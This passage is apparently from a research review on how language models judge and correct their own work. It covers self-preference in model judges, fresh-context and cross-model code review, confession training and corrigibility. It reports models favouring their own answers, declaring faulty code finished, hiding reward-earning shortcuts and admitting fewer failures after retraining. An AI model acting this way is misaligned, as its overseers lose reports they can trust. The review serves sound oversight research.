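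The sceptics are right that older studies exaggerated self-preference, but their own data show that some of it is real. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares them with human labels and subtracts the errors that six unrelated judges also make. Most of the judges still favour answers from their own model or a related one.

#### Eight newer judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in newer models. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

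| Judge | Own answer ranked higher by (places) | Own answer scored higher by (0–5 scale) | Own consultation ranked higher by (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 0.29 |
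| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect was about half as large in 200 simulated consultations with a patient (last column). Scores can mislead because some judges mark more strictly than others. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher.

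Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so we can't say which judge was right about any one of them. But we can say that the judges overrated their own answers by about one place on average. They gave their own answers an average place of about 3.4, while the eight places in any ranking, including the correct one, average 4.5. Random guessing can't explain the difference, because a judge that guessed would also put its own answer at 4.5 on average.

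This bias may have little to do with authorship. A model that believes a certain drug is the best choice will recommend it, and will then approve of any answer that does the same. Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own developer's models 1.27 places higher than judges from other developers did. If the averages are unweighted, the two figures together imply an advantage of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's, so most of the preference extends to text the judge didn't write. The researchers warn that their design can't cleanly separate preference for a judge's own answer from preference for its sibling's, but shared style or shared beliefs would explain this pattern better than authorship.

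Style may matter more than beliefs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues removed style by having ten models pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models' tastes were still recognisable, since a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. Yet when the models rated unlabelled selections, they showed no reliable preference for their own after the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

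That null result is uncertain, because the estimate fell to zero only when the researchers excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. Each of the two gave at least 81% of its ratings to two neighbouring scores. With all ten judges, the estimate was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44 when the analysis let the effect vary by judge.

The findings are easier to reconcile if authorship affects general assessments more than decisions about a particular edit. A model judging an answer has to find the faults itself, and familiar wording may make them harder to see. The models in Guey and Bougault's test received a specific edit, which showed them where to look. Tyen and colleagues found that models could usually correct a faulty step once someone had pointed it out, and this may also be true of their own steps.

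### Is it enough to tell a model who wrote the text?

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a set of story elements was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Half of the labels were false. The researchers paired selections that each judge had earlier rated about equally, then collected 4,800 ratings.

The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, ranging from 0.29 to 0.57 depending on what the judge was rating. Who had really made the selection changed the average by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance.

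Compared with their earlier ratings of unlabelled selections, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" work. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels. The gap between "own" and "other" scores is therefore partly due to lower scores for work labelled as another model's, which a study that only compared "own" with no label would miss.

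The results of Chae and colleagues and those of Khullar and colleagues differ less than their conclusions suggest. Khullar and colleagues found that stating the author of a patch had little effect, typically moving ratings by up to half a point out of ten, or 5% of the range. The shift Chae and colleagues found, 0.29 to 0.57 on a scale from 1 to 7, is 5% to 10% of the range. Khullar and colleagues called their effect weak because placing the patch in the model's own turn had a much larger one. Chae and colleagues had no such comparison, and with thousands of ratings they could detect small shifts.

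#### Tasks with little to check

The rest of the difference probably depends on the task. Nobody can look up whether a set of story elements is original, so a judge has little evidence to use, and a hint about the author can change the judgment. Whether a patch is secure is a more factual question. In a pilot, Guey and Bougault also told models who had written the draft. The models accepted 44.3% of valid edits to "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% of edits to another model's draft. This gives no sign of an effect, but the pilot was small, with 35 edits to 11 drafts.

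Other results fit this account. When Zhu, Li and Liu put different labels in front of wrong answers, GPT-5.5's response depended heavily on the label, but the effect nearly disappeared on arithmetic problems that models had to work out. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that its first answer had come from another model, the answer lost all its influence. Gemma could see only a letter, A or B, so it had little else besides the source to judge the answer by.

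Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect when they repeated their experiment with research proposals, which give a judge more to examine. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, about 2% of the range. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. This suggests the label did more than make judges generous to their own work, since generosity should have raised all the scores. Judges may associate proposals by a language model like themselves with bold ideas that are hard to carry out, but this wouldn't explain why the "another language model" label had a different effect.

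#### Names, labels and position

On 200 of the medical questions, Ansari and colleagues showed each judge the real name of the model that had written each answer. The judges still favoured their own answers, but by slightly less (1.15 places instead of 1.24).

A model's name gives a judge different information from the words "your own". The judge has to identify which name is its own, and a name also carries a reputation. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models tend to associate high-quality text with the GPT and Claude families. The judges also saw all eight names side by side, which could have led them to avoid answers that looked biased. This result doesn't show that authorship labels never matter, but hiding the names clearly does little to remove the bias.

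Telling a model that it wrote a passage doesn't reproduce the larger effect of the passage's position in the conversation. G. and Lindsey offer a possible reason. They found that models register their own text in two ways. One is implicit and shows up as lower uncertainty about the next token. The other appears when a model is asked whether it wrote a passage, and it depends on a different internal mechanism. Saying "you wrote this" might therefore leave the implicit response unchanged.

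They also traced how the implicit response develops in OLMo-3, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. The base model was no more certain about its own text than about other models' text. After training on example conversations, it was more certain about its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended this to text in user messages and without a template, and reinforcement learning widened the gap further. So a newer model could respond to its own writing wherever it appears, which would help explain why Ansari's judges favoured unlabelled answers in a user message.

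This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain how self-recognition could cause bias even though *Know Thyself?* also reports that ten models consistently failed to identify their own text when asked. If the implicit response is separate, a model can react to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it.

### Do reasoning models and the newest models still show these effects?

Training on reasoning mostly removes the failure to correct a planted error. Tsui found small blind spots in reasoning models, and DeepSeek-R1 identified every false step in a small check by Chen and colleagues. The other two reasoning models in that check were less consistent. No outside label significantly changed how often gpt-oss-20B identified the error. Qwen3-30B identified the error much more often when it was presented as a stored memory, but presenting it as a user message or tool result changed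 the rate by at most 3.3 points.

The same training doesn't remove leniency toward finished work. Khullar and colleagues found this leniency in GPT-5 and other recent models, and more hidden reasoning didn't consistently reduce it. When Roytburg and colleagues had judge models reason step by step before voting, self-preference fell for some models but tended to rise for the Qwen models. Ansari's study used judge models released in 2026, and all of them rated their own answers higher than the other judges did.

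These results are compatible if reasoning training teaches a narrower skill than general self-criticism. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for ending with the right answer, so the model learns to correct bad steps before it finishes. It doesn't necessarily learn to criticize an answer it has already given.

#### Reviewing code in a fresh context

Leniency need not make self-review worse in practice. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 competition problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's in a fresh context and submitted a final version. The reviewer couldn't run the code. These are the shares of programs that passed hidden tests:

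| Program written by | No review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |

Each model reviewed both sets of programs, so this design avoids the problem of unequal comparison models. Averaged over the two models, 87.9% of programs passed after self-review and 86.2% after review by the other model. Claude was the better reviewer of both sets, so which model did the reviewing mattered more than whether it had written the programs.

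The detailed results contain a hint of favouritism. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs but only 6 of its own 83. Claude broke 5 of GPT-5.5's working programs and 3 of its own. Both models were thus more willing to change the other's code, although they may also have understood their own code better. Leaving one's own work alone was usually right in this test, but it would have left many errors in place if most of the drafts had been wrong.

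The good results of self-review also agree with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judged their own patches most accurately in a fresh context. Neither study suggests that models are generally unable to assess their own work.

#### The newest models

Some very recent models readily change their own decisions. In *SIRIS* (2026), thirteen models decide whether a recommendation from a simulation still holds despite an error in the simulator, then review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra gained very little, with 17 corrections and 15 new errors. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol improved mainly by restoring sound recommendations that they had at first rejected. The reported results don't include a comparison with reviews of another model's choices, so they don't show whether authorship mattered.

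Models also still give in to people, as Shapira and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 5. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) shows that this can sharply lower accuracy even when the model has the evidence. A user who insisted on a wrong answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 32.9 points, compared with 16.1 points for a wrong answer phrased like a confident assistant's. The insistent user lowered gpt-oss's accuracy by 12.6 points.

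A model can abandon a correct answer without agreeing with the user. When the user insisted, gpt-oss failed to answer correctly 67 questions that it had got right without the hint. It adopted the user's answer in only 19 of these cases and declined to answer in 34. An experiment that counted only agreement would have missed most of these failures.

Recent models are also harder to test because they sometimes notice that a text isn't theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted reasoning that argued against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences. When asked afterwards, the model identified about 35% of these passages as foreign and never misidentified its own reasoning. In nearly half of the trials, its final answer moved away from the inserted position, often with no sign that it had recognised the text as foreign.

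A recent model may reject a planted error partly because it doesn't sound like the model's own writing. This could make the model look better at self-correction than it is. Asking the model who wrote the text is not a reliable check, because GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

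Most experiments so far change several things at once. Tsui changes both the role and the position of an error. Chen and colleagues repeat the error when they relabel it. Guey and Bougault change both which model makes the decision and its relationship to the draft. Khullar and colleagues come closest to separating the causes, but they measure ratings and approvals without offering the model a correction.

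A better experiment would start with tasks that software can check, such as programs with hidden tests. Several models would each write solutions, and every model would review every solution, including its own. The researchers would vary four things independently:

- the role of the message that contains the solution (assistant, user or tool)
- the true author (the reviewing model or another)
- the stated author (the reviewing model, another or nobody)
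- repetition (whether the key claim appears once or twice, word for word)

Repetition needs its own test because repeating an error could make it easier for the model to identify but harder to abandon. Chen and colleagues use a second copy of an error to get the model to notice it. But *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models often repeat wrong answers that are already in their context, whether a user or the assistant gave them, and become more confident after seeing such answers.

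Each solution would then receive either a valid or a mistaken correction. Researchers would have to create the mistaken ones deliberately, for example by replacing a working line with a broken one and running the tests to confirm that the code fails. The two kinds should also look alike. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) rightly measures how often models abandon right answers separately from how often they fix wrong ones. But its users offer no new information when the model is right and relevant evidence when it is wrong. To test whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one, both kinds of correction need to include an argument.

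The researchers would record whether the model names the error, whether its final solution passes the tests, and what replaces a solution that it abandons. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Gaps in the training data | Role matters, but less after training on examples of self-correction |
| Role labels | Role matters whoever wrote the solution, and affects naming more than final solutions |
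| Commitment to earlier choices | Models resist both kinds of correction to their own solutions, mainly in the assistant's turn |
| Deference to the speaker | Models accept both kinds of correction readily, whoever wrote the solution |

The first two predictions overlap, so the experiment would also need to test the same model before and after training on reasoning traces. If training closed the gap between roles for naming but an outside label still helped with finding new kinds of error, the role label would have an effect that the training account doesn't explain. If familiar wording were the only cause, models would favour their own solutions in every role, whatever the stated author, which differs from all four rows.

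Such an experiment would need far more than 85 drafts. Suppose authors reject 15% of valid corrections and other reviewers reject 20%. The number of drafts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.15 and p₂ = 0.20, this is 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 drafts per group.

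Using the same drafts in both groups reduces the number needed. Xiang and colleagues analysed their code reviews with McNemar's test, which compares two conditions by counting only the items on which they differ. In Guey and Bougault's main test, the author and the other model differed on 19 of the 85 drafts. At that rate, about 700 drafts, each judged under both conditions, would be enough.

The commitment account predicts that authorship matters more in the assistant's turn than elsewhere. Testing this requires a larger sample because it means comparing one difference with another. For a five-point contrast with separate drafts in each group, the test takes roughly 7,200 decisions instead of 1,800.

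## What this implies for designing oversight

AI agents already review code written by other AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*). Developers who set up such reviews have to decide which model reviews the code, what it can read and what happens when it objects. No experiment has yet cleanly separated the effects of role, authorship and repetition, but researchers have compared several complete review arrangements.

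### The same conversation or a fresh one

The simplest arrangement is to ask the model to check its work in the same conversation where it did the work. The model still has the instructions and the reasons for its choices, and the software can reuse computation already done on the conversation. Khullar and colleagues mention this reuse as one advantage of follow-up questions. The main drawback is self-attribution bias, the tendency of models to judge their own work more favourably in the original conversation than in a fresh context.

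In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a fresh context helps a model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks, all in Korean. In separate sessions, the model planted five errors in each work, 150 in all. It then reviewed every work three times under each of four conditions, and software matched its findings to the planted errors by location and wording.

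| Review | What the reviewer has | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, once | Full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh context with request | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | Full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores.

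The second review in the same conversation controls for repetition, because any second look might help. The fresh review with the original request controls for knowing what the user wanted. Only the difference between the fresh review and the repeated one is statistically reliable. The fresh review's 1.5-point lead over a single review in the same conversation could easily be due to chance.

The first version of the paper reported clear wins over all three alternatives, based on the first of the three runs. Song later audited the records and found that, for one run of the single same-conversation review, 92% of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song dropped that run. All three differences would have been significant if it had been included, so the broader claim depends on data that nobody can verify.

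The evidence still supports a modest rule that if a model reviews its work a second time, it should do so in a fresh context. But the comparison behind this rule has a flaw, because the model wrote its fresh-context reviews in English and its same-conversation reviews in Korean.

Song expected a fresh context to help partly because of Tsui's self-correction blind spot, but did not measure it. Song's fresh context changes who seems to have written the work, but it also removes the history and makes the input much shorter. Song also tested planted errors rather than errors the model had made while doing the work. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias for work that a model had generated itself, so Song's test may understate the value of a fresh context.

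A fresh context also loses useful information. The single same-conversation review found 18% of the errors about how a work would function in its intended setting, and the fresh review found 13%, though Song didn't test this difference. A reviewer who hasn't seen the request can't tell whether the work does what the user asked. But extra material can mislead a reviewer. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of automatic code review, irrelevant code retrieved as context was a significant source of wrong comments. Giving the reviewer the request but not the author's reasoning seems a sensible compromise, although in Song's experiment the closest condition did worse than showing the work alone.

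Song's paper went through this kind of review. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, and a later one found ten more in the references, including wrong or invented author names in seven of 15 entries. The first version still attributed figures to Tsui that aren't in Tsui's paper. A reviewer who has only the draft can't catch such errors, even in a fresh session.

Asking the reviewer to look again is a poor way to find the errors it missed. In Song's follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round raised the number of planted errors found per work from 2.64 to 3.03 and false alarms from 5.23 to 8.47, so only about one in nine of the additional findings was right.

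### A different model

A model that made a mistake because it lacked some piece of knowledge will still lack it in a fresh context. A different model may not. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions. They calculated how much accuracy a developer would gain if the solver kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer:

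gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy.

Suppose a solver is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer accepts 63 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted answers are right, 14 points more than without review. If the reviewer accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only 5 points.

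Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from a reviewer in another model family. The more a reviewer's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions, possibly because they already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

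A different reviewer also has to be capable. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the 30 works with planted errors and added reviewers from OpenAI and Google. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64. But GPT-5.4 may have been better at the task. On the 29 works that allowed the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

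The mixed pair found 85 errors but also missed 65. Claude found 56 errors on its own and GPT-5.4 found 64. If they had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 96. Some errors are probably hard for every model, so a developer shouldn't treat agreement between two models as two independent opinions.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, as code reviewers. Each model reviewed 2,180 programs in fresh contexts, without knowing who had written them. Half the programs were wrong, and each wrong program was paired with a correct one that the same author had written for the same request. Although the reviewers could write and run tests, they were right only 53% of the time. The seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, and the three strict ones, all from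 OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

This is hard to reconcile with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models in a fresh context could separate working patches from failing ones almost perfectly. Much of the gap is probably because the wrong programs in Cuadron and Gupta's test came from agents that had tested their own code and declared it finished, so the obvious errors were mostly gone. Some hidden tests may also have required more than the request made clear, although models from three families had audited every request for this problem.

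Hiding the author didn't stop the strict reviewers from favouring their own work. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs and 37% to 52% of other models'. They were also much less likely to reject their own correct programs than other models' correct programs. Both differences were around 30 points, so the reviewers were more lenient with their own code but not noticeably worse at judging it. They could barely tell correct programs from wrong ones in either case, and using another model as the reviewer would remove the favouritism without fixing this larger problem.

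Training models to check solutions may help with that problem. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions became much better at it, and also became better at checking another model's solutions. Training only on solving problems improved checking little, and sometimes made it worse.

Developers also need to confirm that a review took place. In Song's second experiment, 14 calls to outside reviewers crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the software at first scored them as reviews that found no errors. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes counting a review only if the system can show that the reviewer received all the material, gave a usable response and was independent of the author.

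### Quoting a model's claim back to it

A developer can keep the conversation's history, without adding a second model, by having the software quote a claim back to the model as if it came from outside. In the experiments by Chen, Su and colleagues, presenting claims this way often made models far more likely to name an error.

But something has to pick out the claim before the software can quote it, and that is often most of the work of finding the error. A system that has flagged 5 × 16 = 96 has more or less found the mistake. The software could instead quote every intermediate claim, but Chen and colleagues' results don't show how many correct steps a model would then reject. Presenting a model's own guess as a stored memory or a calculator result also puts a false record into the conversation, and the model may rely on it later if it doesn't reject the claim.

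Quoting a model's claim back to it under a different label gives it no new evidence. In another part of their study, Cuadron and Gupta sent messages to agents whose code had failed hidden tests. Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. When an oversight system has details of the failure, giving them to the model probably helps more than changing the label on its claim.

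### Training models to report their own faults

Another approach is to train the model itself to disclose what it did wrong. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate report after the main answer. According to a summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest report was separate from the reward for the task, and the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour. A single reward for the whole reply would encourage a model to hide a shortcut that had earned it a good score. With separate rewards, admitting the shortcut does not lower the reward for the task.

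A confession can reveal what no outside reviewer could find in the finished work, such as a test the model skipped. It is less useful for mistakes the model hasn't detected. Cuadron and Gupta, for example, found that agents often declared faulty code finished because their own tests had passed. The model also confesses in the same conversation where it did the work. Khullar and colleagues list confessions among the methods that present the work as the model's own, so self-attribution bias could affect them unless the training overcomes it.

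A model trained to report honestly can also do so in cases its training data didn't cover. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. The fine-tuned model was much more likely to admit to hidden aims in its instructions when asked. However, half of the exchanges contained wrong answers, so the training made the model less accurate on such questions by design.

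*Split Personality Training* raises a similar concern about confessions. Training a model to confess changes the parameters it also uses for ordinary work, which could in theory make that work worse. The paper instead proposes training a small set of added parameters for honest reporting and switching them off while the model writes its main answer.

Later training may also reduce honest reporting. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a small Qwen model to say when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it in 20 separate runs with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. The final models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When the researchers continued training ten times from one state saved halfway through, varying only the random sampling,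 the share of failures admitted ranged from 11% to 88%.

A developer who retrains a model and sees the same accuracy can't assume it still admits its failures. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts, though this lowered the accuracy of the smallest models. Confessions should be less fragile because training rewards them directly, but Feng and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

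### Testing a reviewer on its own work

A reviewer can perform better when tested on supplied examples than it will on its own work. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, the AUROC was 0.99 for another model's patches and 0.89 for patches that a model wrote and rated in the same turn.

The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 can be serious if the developer also uses the supplied patches to set a pass mark. Suppose the ratings of working and failing patches follow normal curves of equal width. The two averages are then 3.29 standard deviations apart at an AUROC of 0.99 and 1.73 apart at 0.89. If the developer sets the pass mark so that only 5% of the supplied failing patches reach it, it is 1.64 standard deviations above their average. If the drop comes entirely from the model rating its own failing patches more generously, their average is about 1.55 standard deviations higher, just below the pass mark,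 and 46% of them get through. Real ratings on a ten-point scale won't follow these curves exactly, but a pass mark set on supplied patches could still let through many more failures than the developer intended.

In a proper test, the model does the kind of work it will do in use, then reviews that work in the format the developer plans to deploy, with the real conversation history if the reviewer will have it. The developer needs an independent way to tell which work is good, such as hidden tests or expert judgement, and should use these results to set the pass mark. The test should include both sound and faulty work and report the reviewer's errors on each.

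Repeating the review in a fresh context, and again with a different model, helps show why a reviewer missed an error. If the reviewer catches the error in a fresh context but misses it in the original conversation, the format caused the miss. If every reviewer misses it, the error is probably hard to find. Cuadron and Gupta's pairs of right and wrong programs are a good design to copy because a reviewer can't do well on them by judging the author's style or the difficulty of the request.

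The developer should also repeat the test after retraining the model, because Feng and colleagues' models changed so much. Khullar and colleagues studied short tasks, so their figures are weak evidence of how a reviewer would behave at the end of an agent's long session. The developer would need to test such sessions to find out.

### Why accepting more corrections can mean fewer right answers

Finding faults is half of oversight. The model that did the work then has to respond to them, and a developer might be tempted to train it to accept as many corrections as possible. An invented example shows the problem. A model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. A critic challenges all 30 wrong answers and also, mistakenly, 14 of the 70 right ones. Compare two versions of the model, assuming that every valid correction it accepts leads to a right answer and every mistaken one to a wrong answer:

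| Version | Valid corrections accepted | Mistaken corrections accepted | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More compliant | 90% | 60% | 27 | 8.4 | 18.6 |
| More selective | 80% | 15% | 24 | 2.1 | 21.9 |

The compliant version accepts 80% of all challenges and the selective version 59%. The compliant version also accepts more of the valid corrections, so it would score higher on either measure, yet it ends with 88.6 right answers and the selective version with 91.9. Developers should therefore test models with both valid and mistaken corrections and measure how well they distinguish them.

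The best balance also depends on the critic, and more compliance makes sense when the critic is very reliable. With the same 30 valid corrections and no mistaken ones, the compliant version would gain 27 right answers and the selective one 24. The selective version does better only when the critic makes seven or more mistaken challenges, that is, when fewer than about 82% of the challenges are valid. The critic in this example finds every error, and none of the model reviewers described above comes close to that.

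The code reviews in Xiang and colleagues' study show that mistaken corrections can outnumber useful ones when the original work is good. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing programs, far more than it broke. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. Because so few of Claude's programs failed, a reviewer had to be more than ten times as likely to fix a failing program as to break a working one to avoid doing net harm. GPT-5.5 was about 2.4 times as likely.

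The reviewer's instructions may have contributed to the damage. Xiang and colleagues always asked the reviewer for a final program without first having it decide whether the draft needed changing. Some of the worst reviews replaced a sound solution with a new one that failed, while the helpful ones tended to repair one detail. Asking the reviewer to show what is wrong before it changes anything might prevent some of these failures, though the researchers haven't tested this.

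### When the overseer is a person

People who oversee a model often want it to tell them when they are wrong and also to do what they say, and these goals can conflict. Models' readiness to defer to a user looks like a failure if the overseer wanted an honest opinion and a success if they wanted control.

If a model yields to the user's role, its agreement tells the overseer very little. Suppose an overseer thinks an objection has a 50% chance of being valid and puts it to the two versions in the invented example. By Bayes' rule,

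P(valid | model agrees) = a / (a + b),

where a and b are the shares of valid and mistaken corrections that the model accepts. Agreement from the compliant version raises the overseer's confidence from 50% to 60%. Agreement from the selective version raises it to 84%.

A model that defers to a role also gives power to anyone who can write in that role. It can't see who is typing, so it is just as obedient to a colleague who misread the task or an intruder using the overseer's account. People aren't a dependable final check either. Cuadron and Gupta point to recent studies suggesting that teams already review agents' work less thoroughly than they used to.

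Overseers have good reasons to want a model to accept correction even when it isn't persuaded. They may have information that the model lacks and have no time, or no permission, to share it. The model's confidence may also be the error. A model that stops only when someone convinces it is hard to control if it argues better than its overseers or holds a mistaken belief that no argument will change. AI safety researchers use the word "corrigibility" for a system's willingness to let people correct it, change it or switch it off. If that willingness depended on the system's agreement, it would fail when people needed it.

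The strongest objection to obedience is that its safety depends on who gives the orders. A model that obeys every order to stop will sometimes abandon good work, while one that also obeys every order to proceed may delete the wrong files or send a payment to a fraudster, even when refusing would be the last chance to prevent the harm.

Much of the conflict goes away if developers treat a model's statements and its actions separately. A model can stop a payment when the overseer tells it to and still report that it thinks the payment was correct. The overseer then keeps control and learns that the model disagrees. How much a model should defer can also depend on the order. Stopping or pausing is usually easy to undo, so a model can do it when one person asks, but before taking an irreversible step it should give a warning and perhaps get confirmation from a second person. Stopping can sometimes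 do harm, though, since halting a half-finished database update can be worse than completing it.

Some evidence suggests that a model can take an objection seriously without breaking correct work. In Cuadron and Gupta's main test, agents worked through 20 requests in a row, each building on the code from the last. A supervisor message after each failed request, saying only that verification had failed, raised the average share of fully completed sequences from 51% to 59%. The researchers then sent the same message to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra after randomly chosen correct submissions. In about 98% of these cases, the code still passed after the agent tried to repair it. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting every other one removed most of the supervisor's benefit.

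These agents handled mistaken objections far better than the models in Kim and Khashabi's multiple-choice experiment, probably because the agents could run the code again and the message contained no wrong answer for them to adopt. A person who objects to a model's work can create similar conditions by describing the problem instead of dictating the solution and by giving the model a way to check.

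Most experiments on user pressure can't show whether models can separate disagreement from disobedience, because they record only a final answer. A model that writes "C" after a user insists on C may have changed its assessment or may just be following what sounds like an order. Researchers could ask the model separately what it will do and what it believes. A developer who wants a controllable model should accept a high rate of compliance in what the model says it will do, but still expect the beliefs it reports to depend on the evidence.
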